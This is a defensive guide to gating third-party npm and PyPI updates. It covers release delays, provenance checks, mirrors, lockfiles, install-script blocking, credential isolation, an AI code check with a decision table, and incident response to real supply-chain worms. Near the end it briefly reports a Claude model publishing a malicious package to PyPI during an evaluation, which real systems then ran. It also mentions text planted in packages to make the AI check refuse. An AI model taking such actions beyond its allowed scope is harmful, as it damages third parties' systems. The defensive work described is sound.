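| pip 26.1 or newer | uploaded-prior-to | P7D |
| uv | exclude-newer | 7 days |
| Dependabot | cooldown | 7 days |
| Renovate | minimumReleaseAge | 7 days |

The defaults differ too. pnpm since version 11 and recent versions of Yarn wait one day, while npm doesn't wait unless the team sets a value. Dependabot waits three days. The optional best-practices preset in Renovate, another update bot, also waits three days for npm packages, according to leotm's request, *Increase Renovate config:best-practices minimumReleaseAgeNpm from 3 to 14 days*.

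A team should set the delay in both the bot and the package manager. If only npm has one, Dependabot proposes versions that npm then refuses to install (Akaike, 2026, *I set up dependabot to match npm's min-release-age*). If only the bot has one, the package manager may add a brand-new transitive dependency while updating the lockfile.

Renovate tries to prevent this by giving npm a cutoff date. But if the lockfile already contains a package newer than the cutoff, npm stops with an error, and Renovate runs it again without the date, logging only a warning. That update therefore goes ahead without the delay. Rebuilding the entire lockfile restores the delay.

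The delay also depends on a trustworthy release date. Since version 42, Renovate by default holds an update if the registry supplies no release date, but earlier versions let it through. For GitHub Actions pinned by hash, Renovate may take the date from a tag's original release. If an attacker moves an old tag to new code, as happened to trivy-action, Renovate can treat the new code as old and let it through immediately.

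### Two objections to waiting

Delaying installation gives scanners more time to find malware, since they examine new releases whether or not anyone installs them. Elastic's monitor, for example, found the malicious axios release in the registry's feed without running any of its code. If victims made most of the discoveries, it would be a serious problem for everyone to wait, because there might be nobody left to notice the malware.

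The objection is stronger for malware that people notice only by its effects. The first malicious release of dforge-mcp, version 0.2.20, broke the package's installation, a failure that a user might report but a scanner might miss. If every team waited seven days, nobody would see such a failure for a week. An attacker can also keep a payload inactive until the usual delays have passed. A team that wants to help find such malware can install new releases immediately on an isolated test runner without credentials.

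The other objection is that a delay holds back urgent security fixes. Renovate exempts security updates from its delay, and so does Dependabot by default, but the package manager's own delay may still block the version the bot proposes. If npm's delay stops its audit command from installing a fix, npm keeps the vulnerable version, prints a warning and exits with an error code.

npm has a list of packages exempt from the delay, min-release-age-exclude. An entry covers every future version of the package, though its dependencies remain subject to the delay. It is safer to add the exception for one update, install the exact version that the advisory lists as fixed, and then remove the exception. The fix should still go through the other checks. With this procedure, the main cost of the delay is that ordinary bug fixes and new features arrive a week late.

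### Checking where a release came from

Provenance lets a gate check which repository, workflow and commit produced a package. On npm, it often comes with trusted publishing, a feature that replaces long-lived publishing tokens. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) explains how this works:

1. The maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and workflow file may publish the package.
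2. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token.
3. npm exchanges the token for a publishing credential that expires within minutes.

A provenance check can catch releases that an attacker uploads from outside the project's pipeline. If all recent releases of a package had provenance and the new one has none, the gate should hold it. Requiring provenance for every package isn't practical yet. Commit, a company that sells package scores, counted the 27 most-downloaded npm packages and found that about half don't use trusted publishing (*Half of npm’s Top Packages Don’t Use Trusted Publishing*).

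Valid provenance is little evidence that code is safe. On 9 September 2026, somebody used the account of dforge-mcp's maintainer for 105 minutes. The attacker changed the release workflow to run on any push to the main branch and to publish without supervision. GitHub then built the malicious version 0.2.21, whose provenance correctly identified the attacker's commit. CloudSEK, the security company that investigated, found no flaw in GitHub or npm; the attacker had used a maintainer's permissions.

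Other malicious releases also had valid provenance, including a version of openapi-react-query-codegen in August, according to Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm*. According to SLSA (2026), a provenance standard maintained under the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), the TanStack packages had valid provenance too, although the attackers' code bypassed the release workflow's conditions for publishing.

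A stricter comparison can still catch some of these releases. In the Red Hat attack of June 2026, someone used a maintainer's account to push a fake release workflow to short-lived branches, which the main branch's protection didn't cover. By default, npm checks the repository and the workflow's filename but not the branch, according to Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks*. Anyone who can push a branch can pass that default check by adding a workflow file with the expected name.

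Proulx (2026) notes in *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, an analysis for the security company BoostSecurity, that the provenance of the Red Hat packages recorded the throwaway branch, but nobody checked it. A gate should therefore compare an update's repository, workflow file and branch with those of earlier releases, and hold it if any of them differ. This would have caught the Red Hat packages but not dforge-mcp 0.2.21, which came from the main branch.

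### The trusted-publishing flaw of October 2026

Bloom Security found that npm identified a trusted repository by its name and ignored the permanent ID that GitHub assigns. If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, the old name could become available. An attacker could then create a repository with that name, add a workflow file with the expected filename and publish new versions of the package without stealing a credential.

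Bloom tested the whole attack on its own package and repositories, and the resulting release had valid provenance. Bloom counted more than 1,500 vulnerable npm packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. The count excluded names that GitHub permanently retires, as it does with some heavily used repositories. Myers, a researcher at Bloom, told Help Net Security that it is unknown whether anyone exploited the flaw.

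Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June 2026, and GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. A new trusted-publishing configuration now expires after 48 hours unless npm has validated it, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent ID. GitHub's statement does not make clear whether the fix also protects configurations that had published a release before it was introduced.

If the provenance includes the repository's permanent ID, a gate can look for this kind of takeover by comparing that ID with the one from earlier releases. Comparing names isn't enough, because the attacker's repository has the same name.

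### An internal mirror of approved versions

An internal mirror is a private registry that holds copies of the package versions a team has approved. The runner installs from the mirror and can't reach the public registry. A mirror that automatically fetches whatever a build requests is only a cache and doesn't provide this protection.

The mirror stops packages that never went through the gate, such as those with mistyped or invented names. It can also stop dependency confusion, in which an attacker publishes a public package under the name of a company's private one, hoping the package manager will install it instead. Microsoft (2026) describes 33 npm packages that used this technique. Their install script checked for the environment variable that identifies a CI machine, to distinguish pipelines from developers' laptops.

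Since version 12, npm by default blocks dependencies that come from a Git repository or an arbitrary web address, which prevents two ways of bypassing the mirror. It still allows packages from local files and folders, as well as downloads from the registry's own host.

If the AI check wrongly approves a package, the mirror will distribute it like any other. The mirror may also keep a malicious version after the public registry has deleted it, so the team has to compare the mirror's contents with new advisories and delete affected versions. Approval should apply to an exact version and hash, because a package can alternate between safe and malicious releases. MemTensor's npm plugin was infected in versions 0.1.21, 0.1.23 and 0.1.25, while 0.1.22 and 0.1.24 were clean.

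The main drawback is the work of approving packages. Bloom estimates that AI agents install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's machine, not counting dependencies. If each were new to the mirror and took 15 minutes to review, the reviews would take about 87 hours a month, so most approvals have to be automatic.

A mirror can also conflict with the delay. JFrog, which sells a mirror product, warns that the newer defaults in pnpm and Yarn can block a package for its first 24 hours even when it comes through the mirror. Companies usually solve this by exempting their own packages. In its documentation, npm advises companies to also own their private scope, the prefix in names such as @company/tool, on the public registry so that nobody else can publish under it.

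### Installing only what the lockfile lists

A lockfile makes every build install the package versions that the team last accepted, with matching hashes. It would have kept out the malicious releases in the table above until somebody proposed an update, whereas a pipeline that installs the latest version on every run could have picked up any of them.

The pipeline has to use the strict form of the install command. On npm this is `npm ci`, which stops if the lockfile doesn't match the project's list of dependencies, whereas `npm install` can change the lockfile. Running pip with `--require-hashes` and a requirements file that contains hashes has a similar effect. Pipeline tools need pinning too, as LiteLLM's unpinned copy of Trivy showed.

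A lockfile also preserves a malicious version that the team has accepted, so CloudSEK advises treating any lockfile that contains dforge-mcp 0.2.21 as a sign of compromise. Using a lockfile takes little effort, but the team needs to update the locked packages regularly, or the project will keep versions with known vulnerabilities.

### Blocking install scripts

npm 12 became generally available on 8 July 2026 (Gooding, *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, 2026). It blocks unapproved install scripts, and the block also covers the automatic compilation that a binding.gyp file triggers (GitHub, *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12*, 2026).

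When a developer approves a script, npm records the exact version by default. If somebody later hijacks the package, the script in the new release needs another approval. A team can instead approve a package by name, but then any future version can run its script. The setting `dangerously-allow-all-scripts` turns the protection off completely, so a pipeline shouldn't use it.

Blocking install scripts would have stopped much of the malware described so far from running during installation. The Red Hat packages started their credential stealer from an install script, and so did the infected packages in the ChainDrop wave. function-flag also ran from an install script, and both the delay and the advisory databases would have let it through.

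Attackers can avoid the block by having their code run when the package is used. The infected MemTensor plugin for npm started its worm when a user launched the AI assistant OpenClaw, and the Python version started it when a program imported the library. The loader in dforge-mcp ran when somebody started the server. The Hacker News' *Seven Malicious Vite npm Packages Use Blockchain C2 to Deliver a RAT* (2026) describes seven packages for users of the build tool Vite whose malicious code also ran on import, then used public blockchains to find the next stage of the malware.

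The build or the tests may load such a package on the same machine a few minutes after installation, so the team still needs to isolate the jobs that use it.

The drawback is that some legitimate packages, especially those that compile native code, stop working until somebody approves their scripts. On PyPI, a package in source form can run code while pip builds it. The option `--only-binary :all:` makes pip accept only prebuilt packages, but some projects don't publish them. Prebuilt packages can still contain startup files like the one in the agent-framework attack.

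### Runners that last for one job

A disposable runner is a fresh machine that the pipeline deletes after a single job. This protects later jobs from malware that tries to stay on the machine. The February 2026 packages with lookalike names installed a Git hook, a script that runs when a developer works with the code, to restore the malware after a cleanup. One MALFEX infection used a scheduled task to restart its components every five minutes. Deleting the machine would remove both the hook and the task.

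Deleting the runner doesn't recover anything the malware has already sent out. The February packages took cryptocurrency keys within seconds of installation. A disposable runner therefore helps little if the job still holds valuable credentials.

The runner also isn't fully disposable if it shares a writable cache with the release job, as in the Cline and TanStack cases. Without a shared cache, each job has to download its packages again, preferably from the internal mirror.

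None of this protects the places where the finished application runs. If a malicious package runs its payload only after a program imports it, and the tests never trigger that payload, the release job may ship the package to customers. The application therefore needs limits on its own credentials and network access.

### Credentials that expire, or aren't there

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen password or token. In the Cline case, somebody published the malicious release eight days after the team had tried to revoke the exposed token. A token with a one-hour lifetime would have expired by then.

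npm revoked its older, permanent tokens in December 2025, as The Hacker News' *npm’s Update to Harden Their Supply Chain, and Points to Consider* (2026) describes. Developers who log in now usually get a session of two hours, and a pipeline with trusted publishing gets a new credential for each run. However, maintainers could still create 90-day tokens that bypass the second login factor. According to Gooding, npm began to phase out the most sensitive uses of these tokens in July 2026.

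Short-lived credentials don't help much against malware that acts immediately. The attackers published all 32 Red Hat packages within 72 seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets*, so even a credential that lasts a few minutes is long enough. A two-hour session obtained through phishing is too.

The better protection is to give the jobs that install and test packages no credentials worth stealing. These jobs can pass the finished application to a separate release job, which checks its hash and publishes it without running any of its code or installing anything new. The release job should request a credential that can publish only this project, so that a worm that steals it can't spread to the maintainer's other packages.

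Separating the jobs takes work, because many pipelines build, test and publish in one place. Some tests also need access to a database or a cloud service. Those tests should use a test account with made-up data, whose loss would do little harm.

### Limiting outbound connections

A team can allow a runner to connect only to addresses on a list. This can stop malware from downloading its next stage or sending out stolen data. The function-flag package, for example, has to download its Windows program before it can do any damage, and the malicious Vite packages have to query a blockchain.

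The list is less effective if it includes a service that attackers can use. The ChainDrop malware uploaded stolen data to a public GitHub repository, as SC Media reports, and many runners are allowed to contact GitHub. According to Help Net Security, the February packages first tried to send data out through a server on Cloudflare's network, then through private GitHub repositories, and finally by hiding it in DNS queries, the requests computers use to look up web addresses.

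DNS can also carry malware into the runner. OpenSourceMalware analysed an npm package, checkout-mobile-bnpl, that runs on import and normally downloads its payload from three web hosts. If a firewall blocks those hosts, the package can rebuild the same program from DNS records. The runner's DNS service should answer only for names on the list, because a rule that covers only web traffic would leave this route open.

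The strictest arrangement is to download the source code and approved packages first, then disconnect the runner from the outside network, including GitHub, before any package code runs. This works well for builds and unit tests that need nothing more from the internet. Other jobs need a list of allowed addresses, which someone has to update when a tool changes its download address or a test starts using a new service.

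The firewall should also report every connection it blocks. If a date library tries to connect to a blockchain, the team has good reason to quarantine the package, even if the AI check passed it.

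## Assembling the gate, testing it and responding to a miss

The safeguards can give conflicting results for the same update. For example, a release may be ten days old and pass the AI check, while a rule-based scan reports a new startup file. The team should decide in advance what the gate does about such conflicts and who handles them, because that is harder to decide fairly while a developer is waiting for the build.

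### The procedure for one update

Three roles are enough for most teams. The project owner maintains the application and wants the update. The package reviewer can read unfamiliar code and judge whether it is malicious. The gate owner keeps the checks running. One person may have two of these roles, but nobody should release an update they proposed.

When a bot or a developer proposes an update, the gate works through these steps:

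1. It compares the old and new lockfiles and lists every package that the update adds or changes, including transitive dependencies.
2. It downloads each archive without running anything and applies the deterministic rules, which always give the same result for the same input. They include the hash comparison, the lookup in a list of known malware, the search for new install scripts and startup files, and the comparison of the release's origin with earlier releases.
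3. The AI check reads each package in its isolated job. It does this immediately, even if the release still has a week to wait, because an early alarm gives the team time to warn the registry.
4. The gate looks up each package in the table below. The strictest outcome for any package applies to the whole update.
5. Just before installation, the gate repeats the malware lookup, since other people may have found something during the wait. It doesn't repeat the AI check, because each extra run gives a malicious package another chance of approval.

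In the table, the first row that fits, reading from the top, determines the outcome.

| Deterministic rules | AI check | Release age | Outcome | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known malware or wrong hash | Any result | Any | Block | Package reviewer, who also searches earlier builds for the package |
| Any other result | Malicious | Any | Block | Package reviewer, who can lift the block for one exact hash |
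| A rule didn't finish | Clean or no verdict | Any | Hold | Gate owner |
| Warning, such as a new startup file, a changed release workflow or a package new to the project | Clean or no verdict | Any | Hold | Package reviewer |
| Nothing found | No verdict after a refusal or a second malformed answer | Any | Hold | Package reviewer |
| Nothing found | No verdict for another reason | Any | Hold | Gate owner, then the package reviewer if the fallback checks don't settle it |
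| Nothing found | Clean | Unknown | Hold | Gate owner, who finds the release date |
| Nothing found | Clean | Under seven days | Hold until the seventh day | Project owner, who can request an exception for a security fix |
| Nothing found | Clean | Seven days or more | Install | Project owner, who accepts the update |

The gate installs a package only in the case shown in the last row, which requires three separate results. It never treats a missing result as a good one, whether that result should have come from the model, a rule or the registry's clock.

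When the package reviewer releases an update, this removes only the reason for that hold, so an update cleared on the second day still waits until the seventh. Holds have no expiry date, because otherwise an attacker could wait for one to lapse while the reviewer was on holiday.

### The Agent Framework releases in the table

The attack on Microsoft's agent-framework in November 2026 is a useful test of this table because the malicious versions came from the real publisher. PyPI quarantined version 1.26.1 after 31 minutes. Version 1.26.2 appeared two minutes later and lasted about eight minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*. TechRadar's estimate of about 150 downloads is roughly the package's average hourly rate applied to half an hour, not a count of victims.

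The startup file launched the stealer in both versions, and in 1.26.2 it was 23 bytes long and contained a single line, according to IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten*.

The next table shows what each safeguard would have done if a bot with no waiting period had proposed 1.26.1 at 20:50 UTC, 15 minutes after the upload. No team has tested these safeguards on the live attack, so the last column indicates whether each result follows directly from the reported facts or is an inference.

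| Step | Safeguard | Effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Lockfile that lists 1.26.0 | Builds keep the clean version until somebody accepts the update | Follows from how lockfiles work |
| Rules | Lookup of known malware | Probably finds nothing in the first minutes | Inference, since somebody has to find the malware first |
| Rules | Search for new startup files | Holds the update | Inference from the reported files |
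| Rules | Comparison of the release's origin | Unknown | Nobody has explained how the attacker got publishing rights |
| AI check | Reading of all changed files | Probably raises an alarm | Inference from what the stealer did |
| Release age | Seven-day delay | Holds the update until PyPI has removed it | Follows from the reported times |
| Installation | Block on install scripts | None, because Python runs the startup file itself | Follows from the reported mechanism |
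| Build | Job without credentials | The stealer runs but finds little | Inference |
| Build | List of allowed addresses | The stealer can't send its data | Inference, if the list leaves out the service it used |
| After the job | Disposable runner | Deletes the startup file but can't recover stolen data | Inference |

At 20:50, the update would have matched the row for warnings, and the gate would have held it for the package reviewer. If the team had no rule about startup files and the AI check had wrongly returned "clean", the gate would still have held the update because of its release age alone. PyPI quarantined the version at 21:06, and the bot could no longer have installed it.

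A lockfile would have protected any project except one that accepted one of the new versions during the roughly 39 minutes they were available, contrary to IT-Administrator's claim that lockfiles would not have protected anyone.

The AI check's result would have depended on which files it read. Help Net Security reports that in version 1.26.2 the attacker restored Microsoft's original initializer, the file that Python runs when a program loads the package, and put the hook elsewhere. A check like CHASE, which starts from the setup file and the initializer, would probably never have reached the stealer.

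A comparison with the public source code would have caught similar attacks. In May 2026, attackers uploaded three malicious versions of Microsoft's package for Azure Durable Functions to PyPI within 35 minutes. None had a matching tag, release or pipeline run in Microsoft's repository, according to the security company StepSecurity. In July, attackers published a malicious release of jscrambler, a tool that protects JavaScript code. Socket flagged it six minutes after publication, and researchers found no matching commit or tag, according to The Hacker News' *Compromised jscrambler 8.14.0 npm Release Drops Rust Infostealer During Install* (2026).

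The "job without credentials" must have no stored passwords and no way to request new credentials. The agent-framework stealer also requested new tokens from Azure and GitHub. A runner in Azure can have a managed identity, which lets programs on the machine request access without a password. The team therefore has to remove that identity from the job, along with the permission to request GitHub identity tokens.

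The case also shows why the table needs a row for rules that don't finish. ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen* reports that Microsoft closed the project's source repository as a precaution. At the end of November, the company still couldn't say when it would reopen. While the repository is closed, a gate can't compare a new release with its source, so it should hold the release instead of skipping the comparison.

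### How much work the holds create

Suppose a team receives 400 updates a week and a person has to review 3% of them. These could be 1% with AI alarms, 1% with warnings from the rules and 1% with no verdict. At 20 minutes each, the 12 reviews take 4 hours a week. Updates that are only waiting for the seventh day aren't included, because the gate releases them automatically.

The share of updates that the gate holds affects this calculation most. At 8%, the team would need almost 11 hours a week. The team should therefore measure its own share by running the gate for a few weeks without blocking anything, while keeping the existing safeguards in place.

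The review load also varies. If holds occur independently and average 12 a week, about two weeks a year will have more than 18. In practice, holds cluster because one large project may release 20 packages on the same day, so busy weeks will be more common. If the model provider has an outage that lasts one working day, about 80 updates will have no verdict. Reviewing them by hand would take nearly 27 hours, so they should wait until the service returns.

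If one update in 10,000 is malicious, this team receives about two malicious updates a year, and its reviewer examines 624 held updates in the same period. A person who finds nothing several hundred times in a row may stop looking carefully. The gate owner can counter this by occasionally placing a harmless test package in the queue and checking whether the reviewer notices it.

### Testing with harmless stand-ins

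The team can test the assembled gate without malware. The test needs a few harmless packages and a stub, which is a small program that answers in place of the model.

| Test | Stand-in | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Package that the gate must block | A startup file that only creates an empty marker file, with the package's hash on the team's own malware list | Block, and no marker file on the runner |
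| Behaviour that the model must recognise | Code that reads a made-up password and tries to send it to the team's test server | AI alarm and block |
| File too large to read | Generated harmless code that is longer than the context window | "No verdict" and hold |
| Refusal | A stub that refuses, then in another run breaks off in mid-answer | Hold for the package reviewer |
| Timeout | A stub that never answers | The set number of retries, then hold |
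| Recent release | A harmless package uploaded a few minutes ago | Hold until the seventh day |
| Ordinary update | A harmless package more than seven days old | Install |

A marker file on the runner means the installation started before the gate had finished its check. The test with an ordinary update is also necessary, because a gate that blocks everything would pass all the other tests.

A stub is better for simulating a refusal than text about a forbidden subject, because it responds the same way every time, even if the provider changes its filter. The stand-in packages should have ordinary names, because the model could flag a package called test-malware by its name alone.

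The harmless stand-in packages used for testing all belong in a private registry that only the test project can reach. *Anthropic Incident* (Sharma, 2026) reports that a Claude model published a malicious package to PyPI during a cybersecurity evaluation, and 15 real systems ran it within an hour, including a security company's malware scanner. Stand-ins on a public registry wouldn't cause the same damage, but strangers and scanners would still download them.

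The team should repeat these tests after every change to the model, prompt, threshold, rules or pipeline. A weekly run is also worthwhile, because a provider can change a hosted model or its filter without notice.

Stand-ins test whether the gate handles each result correctly, but they don't measure how often the model is wrong, so the team also has to run any new model or prompt through its test set. Checking 60 malicious samples and 300 harmless updates five times each would take 1,800 checks and cost about $41 at PyGuard's price of $0.023 per package.

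The gate owner should compare the old and new models sample by sample. If the old model missed 3 of the 60 malicious samples and the new one misses 5, chance could explain the difference. But if the new model repeatedly misses a package that the old one always caught, the owner should find out why before switching.

### Four figures to watch

When measuring coverage, the gate owner should count partly read files separately and break the figure down by registry and file size, because a good average can hide large files that the model never finishes reading. A sudden drop in coverage may mean that a dependency has started shipping bigger bundles or that someone has lowered a limit.

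Refusals should be rare. If they increase across many unrelated packages, the provider has probably changed its filter. If they all come from one package, somebody may have planted text in it. But with an average of one refusal a week, a week with four or more would occur by chance about once a year, so the reviewer should check what triggered the refusals before drawing a conclusion.

An override happens when a person installs an update that the gate blocked or held. A high override rate may mean the check raises too many false alarms, or that people have stopped reading before they approve. To find out which, a second reviewer can re-examine a few overrides each month without seeing the first reviewer's reasons. An override with no recorded reason should count as a fault in the procedure.

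Time to decision runs from the proposal of an update to the final outcome, excluding the planned seven-day wait. The slowest 5% are more informative than the median, because those are the updates where developers are tempted to bypass the gate. Security fixes need a separate figure.

The gate owner can also check the packages the runners installed against the approvals on record. Any package without an approval bypassed the gate, and none of the four figures would show it.

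### When a malicious package has run

An advisory, a blocked connection or a version that suddenly disappears from the registry may be the first sign of a miss. The team should immediately add the version to its malware list and remove it from the mirror, so that no further build installs it. The response then follows this order:

1. Isolate every machine known to have run the package. Disconnect it from the network but leave it switched on, because the memory may contain evidence. In the agent-framework case, StepSecurity advised isolating machines before anybody ran Python or pip on them again, since starting Python would also start the stealer.

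2. Preserve evidence. Copy the memory, the malicious files and the logs, and record their hashes. A hosted runner has usually disappeared by this time, so the team can rely only on logs that it stored elsewhere.

3. Find every build that used the version. StepSecurity's *How to Respond to a Compromised npm Package in Your Organization*, a guide to the company's own products, includes pull requests and developers' machines in this search. Pull requests matter because their pipelines may have installed the package even if nobody merged the change. The search should also cover caches, container images and finished applications, because malware that runs only on import, as in the npm campaign that Microsoft describes, may first run there.

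4. Revoke and replace every credential that the package could have reached, working from a clean machine. Creating a new key isn't enough if the old one still works. After the mistake in the Cline case, it is worth confirming that each old token really fails.

5. Rebuild the affected machines from clean images, and rebuild any software they produced after the package ran. Removing the known files is not sufficient, since other code may remain. The jscrambler malware, for example, set up a Windows task that restarted it every minute.

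For agent-framework, the search in the third step can be narrow. ENTER.CO's *agent-framework, el paquete de Microsoft en PyPI que robó credenciales* recommends checking the pipeline logs of 17 and 18 November. IT-Administrator also recommends checking network logs, which would show requests to the exact address that received the stolen data. The stealer installed nothing permanent in the operating system, but it would have run again whenever Python started in an environment that still contained its files, so cached environments and container images need to be searched even if they are older than two days.

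All of this has to happen quickly. Microsoft disclosed a case in November 2026 in which an AI agent found a leaked secret on GitHub and began taking data from Azure's key store five minutes after it started searching, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026). A team that spends a day collecting evidence before it revokes anything has probably waited too long.

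### Identity tokens that outlive the secrets

Replacing stored passwords doesn't cancel identity tokens that a service has already issued, as StepSecurity warned after the agent-framework attack. An identity token is a signed statement about who is asking for access, such as a particular pipeline job. The service that receives it typically checks the signature and expiry time, and replacing a password changes neither. Researchers saw only the code that requested these tokens, so it isn't known whether the stealer obtained any.

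The team should therefore also remove the permissions behind the tokens. It can end active sessions if the cloud service allows it, withdraw the role that the runner's identity could use, and grant one with fewer permissions after the rebuild. Paulsen told Help Net Security that a build system able to request new tokens is itself a credential, so replacing only the stored keys is an incomplete response.

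An attacker may also have used a token to create new access. After credentials were stolen through the npm package nx in August 2025, a group Google calls UNC6426 used one victim's stolen GitHub token to extract a service account's credentials. The victim's cloud accepted identity tokens from GitHub for a role with far too many permissions, and the attackers used that role to create a new administrator role less than 72 hours after the first theft. They then copied files, destroyed production systems and made the victim's private repositories public, according to The Hacker News' *UNC6426 Exploits nx npm Supply-Chain Attack to Gain AWS Admin Access* (2026).

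Revoking the original GitHub token would not have removed that administrator role. The team has to search its cloud logs, starting when the package ran, for new roles, keys and trust settings. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes US guidance under which customers review their own permissions, while revoking access and investigating incidents can require both the customer and the provider. The gate owner should write down in advance how to end sessions at each provider and whom to contact.

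### Malware that reacts when a token is revoked

The Tensorlake release of October 2026 is another reason to isolate machines first. Somebody pushed malicious files to the project's main branch under a maintainer's name at 01:20 UTC on 7 October. A day later, the project's own release workflow published version 0.5.144, according to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026). An install script started the worm. Under the decision table, either the new install script or the release's age would have led to a hold, and valid provenance would not have counted in the release's favour.

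After stealing a GitHub token, the malware kept checking whether the token still worked. If the owner revoked it, the malware ran a command supplied by the attacker. The Hacker News says the command was likely destructive, and Mishcon de Reya writes that it was designed to wipe the victim's home directory. Akamai reports that the May 2026 variant did this immediately after revocation.

*Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) analyses the same trap in the August keyv worm. That version checked the token every 60 seconds and ran its command when GitHub returned the kind of error a revoked token produces. Marinho cautions that nobody can know what the command does, because the attacker supplies it while the malware is running and can change it. A team should assume the worst when it responds.

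Isolating the machine disarms the trap because the malware gets no answer from GitHub and cannot detect that the token has stopped working. The disconnection has to be complete. A firewall that still permits GitHub would leave the trap active, and a proxy that answers with its own error page might set it off. The proxy risk is inferred from Marinho's description of the check, but dropping the traffic without an answer avoids it.

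Marinho then recommends copying the trap's files without running them, removing the trap, and only afterwards revoking tokens, starting with the npm token so that the worm can't publish more packages. One of the files records when the trap started, which helps to date the theft. The files need to be copied quickly because the trap deletes itself after 24 hours.

The same token may be on several machines, and revoking it could trigger the trap on one that the team hasn't found yet. The team should therefore search for affected builds before revoking it, but the search can't continue indefinitely while a thief holds a working token. If the remaining machines are disposable runners, losing their files does little harm, and the team should revoke the token immediately. If they may include developers' laptops, it is worth taking a short time to disconnect those first.

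Investigators can also infect their own machines by opening an affected repository in Claude Code or the editor VS Code, because the worm adds settings that make these tools run it. They should examine a suspect repository as plain text on an isolated machine, and shouldn't ask a coding agent to look through it.

### Finding out why the gate let it through

Once the machines are clean, the gate owner should look up the stored results for the package and find which row of the decision table it matched. If it matched the last row, none of the three results stopped it, and the team needs to know what each check examined. If it matched a hold, somebody released it, and the recorded reason shows what that person believed. If there is no record, the package bypassed the gate, so a better model would not have helped.

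The team then adds the malicious package to the test set, along with any harmless stand-in that can reproduce the fault. If the package is still available, the team should also report it to the registry. PyPI (2026) says it receives about 700 to 800 new projects a day and works with outside researchers who scan packages and report malware through priority channels. A report from the team can lead the registry to quarantine the package before other users' release-age delays end.
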